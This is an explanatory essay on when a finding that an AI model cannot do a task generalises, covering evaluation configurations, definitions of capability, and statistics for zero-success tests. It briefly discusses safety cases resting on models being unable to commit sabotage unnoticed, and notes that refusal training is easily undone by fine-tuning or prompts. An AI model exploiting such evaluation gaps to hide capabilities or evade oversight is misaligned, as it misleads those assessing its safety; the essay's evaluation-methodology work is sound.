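# When a Finding That an AI Model Cannot Do a Task Holds in Other Settings

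## What is being tested when an evaluation finds that a model cannot do a task?

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can and cannot do. Most systems tested today are large language models, programs that learn from very large quantities of text and produce text in reply to text. The simplest evaluations ask the model questions and grade its answers. An agent evaluation gives the model a task, such as fixing a bug in a program or breaking into a practice server, and lets it act on a computer over many steps. Some evaluations produce a negative finding, meaning that the model failed the task or succeeded too rarely to count as able to do it.

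A negative finding shows only that the model failed while working in a particular piece of software, with certain tools and permissions, and within a certain limit on text or time. Whether it would also fail in another setting depends on why it failed in this one, and a report that gives only the result doesn't show why.

### How an agent evaluation runs

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes Inspect, a software package for building evaluations. UK AISI's *Tutorial* for Inspect includes a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to find a short string of text, the flag, on an isolated Linux machine.

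A run begins when the scaffold, the software around the model, sends the model instructions and a list of tools. The capture-the-flag exercise has two tools, one that runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and one that runs Python code. A language model cannot run anything itself, so it writes text that names a tool and the command to pass to it. The scaffold runs the command on the isolated machine, adds the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model for its next step. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit. The limit in this exercise is 30 messages, and an evaluator can also cap the time, the cost or the number of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A separate piece of code, the scorer, checks whether the submitted answer contains the flag. If it does not, the model may try again, up to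 three submissions in all.

Scaffolds differ in how much they add to this loop. According to UK AISI's guide to custom agents, the standard scaffold in Inspect also prompts the model to continue and handles conversations that exceed the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. An evaluator can also replace the scaffold entirely, and the tutorial shows how to use Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, both coding agents, in place of the simple loop.

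In an invented example, an evaluator wants to know whether a model can reproduce the main result of a published paper, the accuracy of a small image classifier. The model receives the paper and the data, and must write and run the code and save the accuracy to a file. It works in a simple scaffold, with a shell that has no network access and a budget of 2 million tokens per attempt, or very roughly 1.5 million English words. The model makes 30 attempts, each from a fresh start, and the scorer compares the number in the file with the published one. No attempt succeeds, and the evaluator reports that the model cannot reproduce the paper.

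### The parts of a configuration

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) divides the description of a system under test into its identity and its operational context. The identity covers fixed attributes such as the name, the version and any fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). The operational context covers background conditions, namely the means of access, settings such as the randomness of the output, auxiliary tools, and the budget. A configuration is the full setup in which a test result arose, made up of the identity, the operational context, the prompt, the permissions and the safeguards.

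| Part | What it is | In the invented test | In deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact trained model, with any fine-tuning | One dated release | Often the same at first; changes with updates |
| Scaffold | Software that feeds the model inputs, runs its actions and decides when to stop | A plain loop | Commonly different |
| Tools | Functions the model can call | A shell | Commonly more, such as a browser |
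| Permissions | What the system may reach or change | Its own files, no internet | Commonly wider |
| Safeguards | Measures that make the system decline or block certain requests | Standard refusal training, which this task does not trigger | Vary with the product and the customer |
| Prompt | The instructions | "Reproduce the main result of this paper" | Users write their own |
| Budget | The tokens, time, money or attempts allowed | 2 million tokens per attempt, 30 attempts | Depends on what the user will pay |

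Tools and permissions are separate, even when one program involves both. For example, the shell is a tool, but whether its commands can reach the internet is a permission. Permissions can also apply to single actions. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*, a reference page for Inspect, describes approval policies that an evaluator can apply to an agent's tool calls. The scaffold and the tools are harder to separate. NVIDIA's documentation for its testing software describes the agent harness, another word for the scaffold, as the component that determines which tools the model can use. Anyone who changes the scaffold may therefore also change the tools, perhaps without meaning to.

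A company that builds a product on a model often changes the scaffold, tools, permissions and prompt all at once, leaving only the model version the same as in the test. A single model may also run in several settings at once. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks, tells developers of the most capable systems to account for internal tools that are "less restricted than product surfaces". Safeguards also vary. Anthropic's running log of changes to that policy (2026) includes a 2024 plan for a tiered system under which vetted partners could receive adjusted safeguards.

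### Four explanations of one failure

Thirty failures in a row say little about their cause. In the invented case at least four explanations fit the evidence.

- The model lacks a skill. The paper describes a crucial step of the training procedure in two terse sentences, and the model never works out what the step is.
- A package is missing. The code needs a software library that is not on the machine. With network access, one command would have fetched it.
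- The budget ran out. The model had a sound approach and was still correcting errors when it reached 2 million tokens.
- The scorer rejected a correct answer. The model wrote "87.4%" and the scorer was looking for "0.874".

The scorer problem is common enough that UK AISI's tutorial includes an example of it. In mathematics problems, 2x+3 and 3+2x are the same answer, but a program that compares them character by character will mark one wrong. The tutorial's scorer instead uses a language model to check whether the two expressions are equivalent, which fixes the false rejections but makes the score depend on another model's judgement.

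One cause of failure can also lead to another. Without the library, the model might use 1.5 million tokens writing a substitute and then run out of budget just as it starts the main task. The attempt would score zero, as it would if the model had misunderstood the paper from the start.

To tell these cases apart, someone has to read the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and what came back. Software can help. Inspect has scanners that use a model to flag finished transcripts containing refusals, signs that the tested model recognised the test, or a badly configured environment. Sorting the failures still takes judgement and can go wrong in both directions, as METR, a research organisation that evaluates models for dangerous autonomous abilities, acknowledges about its own guidelines in its *Resources*. Evaluators overestimate the model if they wrongly blame the setting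 for a failure, and underestimate it if they wrongly blame the model or if an easily fixable weakness never shows up as a distinct failure that they could correct for.

METR also tries to prevent the problem when it designs tasks. It avoids tasks where performance depends heavily on tooling and aims for ones that depend on reasoning, exploring and recovering from errors. Failing one of these is better evidence about the model than failing because a library was missing, but evaluators still need to check the budget and the scorer.

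### Three claims behind "the model cannot do it"

The evaluator who reports that the model cannot reproduce the paper may mean any of the following.

1. No attempt succeeded. This is a record of 30 runs.
2. The success rate in this configuration is below some level, say 5%. The success rate is the probability that one attempt succeeds, so this is a claim about all the attempts the evaluator might have made under the same conditions.
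3. The success rate is below 5% in every configuration of a stated range, for instance with any publicly available scaffold, with or without network access, and with up to 20 million tokens per attempt.

The test recorded 0 successes in 30 attempts. Let *p*(*c*) be the success rate in configuration *c*, *L* the chosen level, *c*₀ the tested configuration and *R* the stated range. The claim about one configuration is that *p*(*c*₀) < *L*, and the range claim is that *p*(*c*) < *L* for every *c* in *R*.

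Inferring a claim about one configuration from the record is a statistical problem, since a model with a true success rate of 5% would still fail 30 times in a row about one time in five. More attempts reduce that uncertainty, but they do not support the claim about the range. Three thousand failures on a machine without a network would not help resolve the question of the missing package. Only evidence from other configurations, or an argument for why the differences between them do not matter, can support a claim about the range, and a single configuration in *R* with a success rate of 5% or more would refute it.

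Which of these claims are true depends on which of the four explanations is correct. If the scorer rejected correct answers, even the record is false, because the model reproduced the paper and the evaluator missed it. If the package was missing, the record is true. The claim about the configuration is also true, because the model will keep failing there as long as the library is absent and it cannot write a working substitute. But the range claim is doubtful if *R* includes network access. The same holds if the budget ran out and *R* includes larger budgets. The three claims can all be true only if the model lacks a skill and nothing in the range, such as a clearer prompt or a better tool, makes up for it.

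Carro and colleagues distinguish internal validity, the extent to which a result is true of the test setting itself, from external validity, the extent to which it is a guide to behaviour elsewhere. The faulty scorer is a failure of internal validity. The missing package leaves internal validity intact, and a careful evaluator could repeat the experiment and get the same zero, but it makes the result a poor guide to any setting with a network connection. Neither kind of validity settles whether the model has the underlying ability, and Carro and colleagues add that failing to perform a task doesn't necessarily mean a model lacks the competence to do it.

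The range of configurations to test depends on who will use the model and how. No set of tests could cover every conceivable configuration, so a claim that the model would fail in all of them is not worth making. If a company will run the model only inside its own product, on machines without network access, a narrow range may be enough. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, outsiders can fine-tune it and build any scaffold they like, so the range has to include what they could plausibly do.

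### Why safety decisions need the range claim

Carro and colleagues note that developers and regulators use capability evaluations to decide whether a system is safe to deploy, and that the EU's AI Act builds benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, into several of its provisions. In such decisions, a finding that a model cannot do a task can justify lighter protection. For example, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* explicitly allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing standard of protection if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds that called for more.

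Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, still ties protections to capability thresholds. One threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out catastrophic sabotage. Anthropic recommends that a developer whose systems reach this threshold make a strong argument that they will not carry out such sabotage. At first the argument may "rely heavily on capability limitations". Later it will probably need other support as well, though Anthropic says it will likely still include assessments showing that the models cannot commit sabotage unnoticed.

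An argument of this kind depends on the range claim. The sabotage would take place in the company's working systems, with the access that models have there, so a failure on an isolated test machine is relevant only if the model would also fail in those systems. The relevant range is wider for chemical and biological weapons, because the policy calls for developers to consider people who steal a model's weights or modify the model, and who can then choose its configuration. The policy does not fix the tests in advance, and Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail on which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

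One argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation the report lists is that they might have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes.

Other developers have similar frameworks. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* commits the company to detecting when a model reaches certain capability levels and to preparing mitigation plans for when one does. OpenAI was rewriting its own framework in August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but on September 1 it still applied the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity to a model named Astra. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI explains that it did so because, "with the right tools and access", Astra can find unknown security holes and work out attacks that use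 them, against a wide range of well-defended systems and without a human directing it at every stage. OpenAI needed to find only one suitable combination of tools and access to support that statement, but to rule the capability out, it would have had to show that Astra fails with every combination an attacker might plausibly assemble.

Developers have found it hard to rule out a capability in practice. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out such a capability with confidence, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. In its October 2024 review of the policy's first year, Anthropic had found that some evaluations left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as prompting it to write out its reasoning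 before it answers, or taking the best of several answers. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low and began to track such gaps systematically. Anyone with access to the models could have used both techniques, so the evaluations needed to cover them.

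## Does failure in one setting show that the model lacks the ability?

When the evaluator in the invented example reports that the model cannot reproduce the paper, most readers will take this as a fact about the model that would stay true if it ran on a different machine. Whether 30 failures support that reading depends partly on what it means for a model to have an ability. Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* that the field has no agreed definition. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin build one by starting with a crude test and repairing its faults.

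### Competence and performance

In the crude test that Harding and Sharadin call the naive evaluation protocol, an evaluator gives the model one task under one set of conditions. The evaluator then concludes that the model has the ability if it succeeds and lacks the ability if it fails.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a man named Kevin can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. If Kevin judges a single vase correctly, he may have guessed, so the evaluator should show him many vases and look for reliable success. A single failure is equally weak evidence that an ability is missing. According to *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), one failed item is an observation rather than a diagnosis, because random variation in the output or ambiguous wording may have caused it.

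Repeating a test does not correct for conditions that hide an ability. Suppose that Kevin examines a hundred vases in a badly lit room and does poorly. He may still have the skill, and would show it in daylight. Cognitive scientists call the underlying ability competence and the observed behaviour performance. A language model's performance can depend on conditions such as the prompt, the method of choosing each word from the probabilities that the model assigns, and even the way software cuts text into tokens. Harding and Sharadin cite an experiment in which a change to this last step significantly improved scores on the Abstract Reasoning Corpus, a set of pattern puzzles.

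*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) uses the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that a model lacks a competence whenever it fails a test of it. The paper distinguishes three kinds of factor that can make a model fail a test despite having the competence.

- The task may demand something extra. Language models did well on analogies between strings of letters, but their scores fell when researchers shuffled the alphabet. One group concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter.
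- The model may have too little room to compute. The same model can fail a problem when it has to answer at once and solve it when it can write out a long chain of reasoning first, much as a student may need pen and paper.
- Processes inside the network may interfere with one another. Some small networks learn a general method for modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock face) but go on making errors because answers they memorised earlier get in the way.

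The first two closely resemble problems the model may have had in the invented test, where it may have lacked a software library or run out of tokens. Testing the model in a different configuration would reveal either one. Interference is harder to find because extra tools or tokens may not remove it, and Millière and Rathkopf recommend examining the model's internal workings.

Reproducing a paper also takes several skills at once, which makes a failure harder to interpret. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, describes a statistical model from educational testing for such tasks. A test-taker who has every skill an item requires answers correctly with probability 1 − *s*, where *s* is the chance of a slip. A test-taker who lacks at least one of the skills answers correctly with probability *g*, the chance of a lucky guess. If *s* is small,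 30 failures in a row suggest that at least one skill is missing, but they don't show which. The formula also has no separate term for a missing library, so an evaluator who applied it to the invented test would mistake the missing library for a missing skill.

### One working configuration is enough

A natural repair is to define ability by the best conditions available. On what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis, a model is able to do a task if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds. They suspect that most machine-learning practitioners already think this way. If *L* is now the level that counts as reliable, the two possible verdicts on the success rate *p*(*c*) are:

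- able: *p*(*c*) ≥ *L* for at least one configuration *c*;
- not able: *p*(*c*) < *L* for every configuration *c*.

Success is therefore stronger evidence about a model's ability than failure is. If someone connects the test machine to the internet and the model then reproduces the paper in 25 of 30 attempts, that is strong evidence that it has the ability, and the 30 earlier failures don't weaken that evidence. They show only that the model couldn't reproduce the paper in the original configuration.

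A single success is weaker evidence of an ability than a configuration that works reliably. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token at random. It has a tiny chance of writing any answer, but nobody would say it can do mathematics. How much reliability to require depends on the task. They note that an evaluator might worry about any situation in which a model produces hate speech.

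### Success by coincidence

Harding and Sharadin then object that the orthodox analysis counts successes that don't show the ability. Kevin might sort a hundred vases correctly because he has memorised which ones are forged, or because he is sorting them by wear and the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. A language model told to answer 57 to every question will get 23 + 34 right without adding. BERT, an early language model, did something similar on standard tests of whether one statement follows from another. It scored well largely by using shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its performance fell on examples that researchers wrote to make these shortcuts fail.

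The invented test has the same weakness, because the paper states the accuracy the scorer checks for. A model could copy "0.874" into the file without running any code. Under the orthodox analysis, a model prompted to do this would count as able to reproduce the paper.

Their solution is a conditional analysis, in which a model is able to do a task if there are background conditions in which it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A model tries, in their sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. This definition does not commit them to the view that models have intentions. Their behavioural test for trying has two parts. The output should change when the evaluator changes something that matters to the task, and stay the same when the evaluator changes something that does not. For addition, replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, and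 replacing "What is" with "What is the sum of" should not. In the invented example, deleting half of the training images should lower the accuracy and renaming the data folder should make no difference, whereas a copied number would stay the same in both cases.

A wrong output counts against a model only if the model was trying to do the task. Harding and Sharadin therefore propose that evaluators run many queries under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs in which the model did not try, and measure the success rate among the rest. By their standard, the model has the ability if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions, and lacks it otherwise.

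Refusals therefore don't count as evidence about ability. Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that rewards responses people prefer, to make models decline harmful requests. Harding and Sharadin argue that for most capabilities, this training changes how often the model tries but not how likely it is to succeed when it does. They point out that a little further training easily undoes the effect and that suitable prompts get around it. Thirty refusals to write malware are almost no evidence about whether a model could write it. But discarding refusals leaves less evidence. If a model refuses 28 times and fails twice, any conclusion about its ability rests on two attempts. Harding and Sharadin warn against ability claims when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries.

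The protocol supports a verdict of "not able" less well than a verdict of "able". The evaluator tests only some sets of conditions, but "not able" also covers the untested ones. That verdict is sound only if the tested sets include one about as favourable as any left out. Harding and Sharadin suggest fine-tuning the model a little as a partial substitute for searching through more conditions. If a small amount of training makes the model succeed, that is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. Failure after fine-tuning is less informative. Anwar and colleagues write that prompting and fine-tuning often reveal new capabilities but cannot rigorously establish that a model lacks one.

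The test for trying also has limits. In translation, almost any change to the input matters to the task, so the second half of the test cannot be applied. Harding and Sharadin also discuss a hypothetical model trained so well that no prompt could get it to attempt hate speech. Perhaps it would still succeed if it tried, but most people would say it had lost the ability. They respond with an optional requirement that the model also have a practically available action that would lead to success. For a model that only writes text, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that carries it out.

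### Where the model ends and the scaffold begins

All of this assumes that the evaluator can separate the model from its conditions. For Harding and Sharadin, the model is only the core function that takes a list of tokens and scores each possible next token. They treat everything else, including the code that turns text into tokens, as background conditions. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), by contrast, define an agentic LLM in *Agentic Large Language Models* as a language model plus its harness.

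Harding and Sharadin consider the choice largely a matter of convention, but they offer a rule for making it, which they call the fixed point perspective. To the extent that evaluators hold a feature of the scaffolding fixed across all evaluations, it makes sense to treat that feature as part of the model. If everyone who tested the model in the invented example used the same plain loop, it would be reasonable to count the loop as part of what they tested, and "it cannot reproduce the paper" would be a claim about the model and loop together. Once other teams test the same model in other scaffolds, the loop becomes one condition among many, and the 30 failures are evidence about the model in that loop.

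Suppose a company puts a perfect filter on a model's output, so that no harmful text ever reaches a user. Harding and Sharadin say that the model keeps its generic ability to produce the text but lacks the ability specific to that deployment. A report could truthfully say that the filtered product cannot give users harmful text, but this would be false for anyone who obtained the model without the filter.

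### Did the scaffold reveal the ability or supply it?

Success in a rich scaffold can be inconclusive about a model's abilities, just as failure in a poor one can. Anwar and colleagues describe a model that can add but not multiply. A long prompt that explains how to multiply by repeated addition, with worked examples, can get it to multiply. They argue that it is unclear whether the prompt revealed an ability or taught the model a new one.

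The crucial step in the invented paper, described in only two terse sentences, raises the same problem. An evaluator might tell the model to reread the section on training, explain the step in a page of plain English, or paste in finished code. Success after the first prompt would suggest that the model could have worked out the step all along. Success after the third would show little more than that it can run a program. Success after the second is harder to interpret. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) would settle the matter by definition, because it classes a capability as latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and as absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. On that definition, success after the page of explanation would reveal a latent ability, but so would success after the multiplication lesson, where the prompt contained the whole method.

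Tools make credit even harder to assign, because part of the work then happens outside the model. Anwar and colleagues mention the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result. It gives each participant the average amount that it adds when the participants join one at a time, over every possible order. Suppose that the model alone never reproduces the paper, the scaffold alone never does, and together they succeed 60% of the time. Whichever joins second adds all 60 points, so each receives 30. If the scaffold instead contains finished code that would succeed 60% of the time by itself, the scaffold receives all 60 and the model none. The rule handles that case well, but it is less helpful with the page of explanation. The page does nothing without a model to read it, so it leads to the same equal split as a scaffold that only keeps the model from stopping early. Anwar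 and colleagues leave open which rule, if any, suits language models.

An experiment can at least help find which step causes the failure. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) distinguishes a model's natural capability on a task from its intrinsic capability. Natural capability is the model's success rate with no help, and intrinsic capability is its success rate when the experimenter supplies correct results for the steps that the task depends on. The evaluator in the invented example could supply a working version of the terse step and leave the rest to the model. If the success rate rose from zero to 70%, that step was the main obstacle, but if it stayed at zero, the evaluator would have to look for another cause.

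Sometimes we can assess what an AI system can do without first deciding whether an ability comes from the model or from another part of the system. In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues study AI systems, which include prompts and databases as well as the model, because these strongly affect what a system can do. They write that a model may have no offensive cyber capability of its own and still show one when its prompt contains the documentation for hacking software. An attacker would not care which component supplied the capability. The source matters more to someone predicting whether the capability will appear in a different scaffold, where the documentation may be missing.

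### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Sharkey and colleagues define three kinds of capability rather than give a single yes-or-no answer. The three differ in which affordances they take into account, meaning the resources and opportunities a system has for influencing the world.

**Contextual capabilities** are what a system could do right now with the affordances it has. A system without internet access is not contextually capable of browsing the web, even if it would browse well with access.

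**Reachable capabilities** also include whatever the system could do with affordances it could obtain from its present position. For example, a system such as GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, may be unable to add two six-digit numbers on its own, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator there and use it to add them.

A system's **absolute capabilities** are what it could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A system with no internet access may have the absolute capability to browse, and a trained chatbot has the absolute capability to converse even when nobody has loaded it.

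Whether the system in the invented example can reproduce the paper depends on which kind of capability is meant and on why the system failed. In the table, each cause is assumed to be the only obstacle, and the token budget counts as an affordance.

| Cause of the failures | Contextual | Reachable without a network | Reachable with a network | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing package | No | Only if the model can write a substitute | Yes, by downloading it | Yes |
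| Budget ran out | No | No, since the model cannot raise its own limit | Only if code found online saves enough tokens | Yes |
| Missing skill | No | No | Perhaps, if it finds an explanation or the original code | Depends on what help counts |
| Faulty scorer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

An evaluator who reported only contextual capabilities would miss how network access changes what the model can do about the missing package. But the broader notion of reachable capabilities does not measure the model's own skill at arithmetic, since the calculator does the adding in the six-digit example. Sharkey and colleagues can accept that because they want to know what effects a system could have on the world.

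### Why a negative claim needs a range

Under both the orthodox analysis and the notion of absolute capability, a model has an ability if it can succeed under at least one set of conditions. Taken literally, this standard makes nearly every negative claim false. For example, in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a Google language model, to an external memory. A short program fetches a prompt from the memory, sends it to the model, stores any values that the model assigns in its reply, and repeats until it reaches an instruction to halt. Without any change to the model's weights, the combination simulates a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can carry out any computation if it has enough time and memory.

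Training an image classifier is a computation, so with the right program in memory, Flan-U-PaLM could in principle reproduce the invented paper. The process would be hopelessly slow, and someone else would have to write the program. Harding and Sharadin could reply that this setup is a new model, since they suggest treating an especially complex scaffold as creating one. But the main loop that Schuurmans wrote is only about ten lines of Python, and the knowledge of how to do the task would be in the program loaded into memory. The complexity of a scaffold is therefore a poor guide to how much it contributes.

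A claim that a model cannot do a task is meaningful only if it limits how much the model can write as well as what scaffold it can use. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) argues that the software reading the model's replies in the earlier experiment did some of the work. It then shows that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, can simulate a universal Turing machine with one fixed prompt and no outside help, by correctly applying 2,027 simple rules to its own growing output. This result depends on letting the model write without limit.

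At the other extreme, an evaluator could consider only the tested configuration. Every failure would then count as an inability, including the one caused by a missing library. A useful range of configurations lies between these extremes. For example, Harding and Sharadin would let only the prompt vary for a commercial model behind a web page, because users control nothing else. The evaluator should also specify what help is allowed, because otherwise a prompt containing the finished code would refute any claim of inability.

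The range suggested earlier for the invented model covered scaffolds, network access and budget but not prompts, so it needs another condition, such as that the prompts do not explain the method. Even with that condition, researchers disagree about whether testing can ever support a claim about a whole range like this.

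## How many failed attempts establish a failure in one setting?

A claim about a range of configurations includes a claim about each one, so it is easiest to start with one fixed configuration. In the invented example, the model failed 30 times with its plain loop, its shell without a network and its 2 million tokens per attempt. Those failures don't show that *p*, its success rate in that configuration, is zero. A model that succeeds once in 50 attempts on average has a better than even chance of failing 30 times in a row.

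### The upper bound after zero successes

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a success rate of 20%, 30 attempts would all fail only about once in 800 tests, so an evaluator who sees 30 failures can reasonably rule out that rate. At a success rate of 5%, all 30 would fail about 21% of the time, which is far too often to rule it out.

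By convention, the line between the two is usually a chance of 5%. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the success rate at which *n* failures in a row would have exactly that chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For *n* = 30, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the success rate in this configuration is below about 9.5%, but not yet that it is below 5%.

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Tokens in the invented test, at most |
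|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 20 million |
| 30 | 9.5% | 60 million |
| 59 | just under 5% | 118 million |
| 100 | 3.0% | 200 million |
| 299 | just under 1% | 598 million |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% | 6 billion |

To put the success rate below 1%, the evaluator needs 299 attempts that all fail, because 299 is the smallest *n* for which 0.99^*n* is at most 0.05. Lowering the bound by another factor of ten takes about ten times as many attempts.

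Medicine has a shortcut for the same calculation. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) advises surgeons who have seen no complications in *n* patients to take 3/*n* as the maximum risk. The rule works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The paper recommends it for more than 30 patients. At 30, the rule gives 10%, which is close to the exact figure.

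The probability that *p* is below 9.5% also depends on what the evaluator believed before the test, so the bound does not mean that this probability is 95%. An evaluator who began by treating every success rate as equally likely would be 95% sure that *p* is below 9.2%, which is almost the same bound. One who had watched similar models reproduce similar papers would arrive at a higher bound. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* reports that Jovanovic and Levy worked out versions of the 3/*n* rule for both kinds of prior belief.

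### When the user can try again

A low success rate per attempt may still matter to someone who can make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. If *p* is 5%, the evaluator had about a 21% chance of seeing 30 failures in 30 attempts, while a user who ran the same configuration 100 times would have a more than 99% chance of at least one success. The user would also have to recognise a success, which is easy here because the paper states the correct accuracy.

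Researchers call this chance pass@*k*. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents 20 times on each of 507 business workflow tasks, uses the standard estimate, which is the share of all possible sets of *k* recorded attempts that contain at least one success. If every attempt failed, the estimate is zero for every *k*. For the invented model, estimated pass@30 is zero, although the true value would be 95% if its success rate were 9.5%. A reader who sees only the estimate could easily mistake it for proof that repeated attempts don't help.

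### What counts as one attempt

All of these formulas assume that the attempts are independent and have the same success rate. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark with eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks, states the same condition for its repeated-success statistic and specifies that the task and configuration must stay fixed. In one setting, one of the models did not fully pass 11 of the 25 tasks in any of its eight attempts. Even if the attempts were independent, eight failures on any one of those tasks would be consistent with a success rate of up to 31%.

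An attempt has to be a complete run from a fresh start. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adapting each one to the last reply, has run one trial. Similarly, a model that submits three answers during one run at the paper has made one attempt.

Attempts that start fresh can still fail for a shared reason. For example, the evaluator may have run the 30 attempts in three batches of ten, and the machine may have been slow during one batch. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the batch size and *ρ* measures how strongly results within a batch are correlated. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 30 attempts carry about as much information as 16 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an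 approximation and recommends modelling the dependence to get the exact bound, but both methods raise the bound.

### Planning a test that could support the claim

Thirty attempts were too few to support the claim that the success rate is below 5%. Even if a model fails all 30, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 9.5%. The test therefore had zero power, where power is the probability that a test will support a claim when the claim is true.

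In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a workshop paper at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi treat a negative finding as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator assumes that the model's success rate is at least a chosen threshold, *p*₀, and rejects that assumption only if the model succeeds so rarely that the result would be improbable at *p*₀. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi claim that several widely cited negative findings are underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The abstract does not name these findings, so the claim is hard to check from the abstract alone.

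With a threshold of 5%, the shortest adequate plan is 59 attempts with no successes. But a model with a true success rate of 1% would meet that standard only 55% of the time. If the plan were instead 93 attempts with at most one success, the model would meet it 76% of the time. The evaluator has to choose between the plans in advance. Someone who planned 59 attempts, saw one success and then extended the test to 93 would have two chances to declare the capability absent. If the true rate were 5%, the risk of wrongly declaring it absent would be about 7.5% rather than 5%.

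A sequential test lets the evaluator check the results after every attempt without this penalty. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which compares how well two success rates explain the results so far. Suppose the evaluator wants to rule out a 5% success rate, and to declare the capability absent if the model's rate is 1%. The test tracks how many times more likely the results are under a 1% rate than under a 5% rate. Each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each success divides it by 5. With a 5% risk of error in each direction, the evaluator declares the capability absent if the ratio reaches 19, and stops without declaring it absent if the ratio falls to 1/19.

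In this example, the test can stop after 72 failures in a row. One success adds about 39 to the number of failures needed. A fixed plan with the same two error rates takes 181 attempts. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that when the model really lacks the capability, their sequential test takes on average up to 40% fewer attempts than an equally reliable fixed plan.

An evaluator who tests for many capabilities needs more evidence for each. If a model has ten dangerous capabilities exactly at the threshold, and each test has a 5% chance of missing one, the chance of missing at least one is about 40% when the tests are independent. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) gives the same figure for ten tests of any kind and describes the simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number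 of tests. For ten capabilities and a threshold of a 5% success rate, the correction raises the requirement from 59 failures in a row to 104 for each capability. The paper also derives a correction from Simes's less strict method, which holds only the strongest of the ten results to 0.5%, the next to 1%, and so on up to 5%.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a paper on measuring how much AI helps people to do harm, warns that the Bonferroni correction can hide real risks. Studies of harmful help usually begin by assuming that the model gives none, so a stricter correction makes a real risk harder to detect. Because Bukkapatnam and Karuturi instead begin by assuming that the capability is present, a stricter correction makes it harder for them to declare a model safe.

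### How much should the failures change an opinion?

Kaur uses a likelihood ratio to measure how much evidence a clean result provides. The argument concerns harm rates, meaning how often a model gives harmful output, rather than whether it has a capability. Suppose a model produces no harmful output in 520 prompts, the size of a public test set called AdvBench. One hypothesis puts its harm rate at 0.1% and the other at 0.05%. The ratio of the chances of a clean result under the two hypotheses is

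((1 − 0.001) / (1 − 0.0005))^520 ≈ 0.77.

A ratio of 1 would mean no evidence either way. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely would now put the probability of the higher one at about 44%. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same clean result would favour the lower one by a factor of nearly 14. Such tests can therefore provide strong evidence about common harms but very little about rare ones, which is why Kaur rejects the view that they are worthless.

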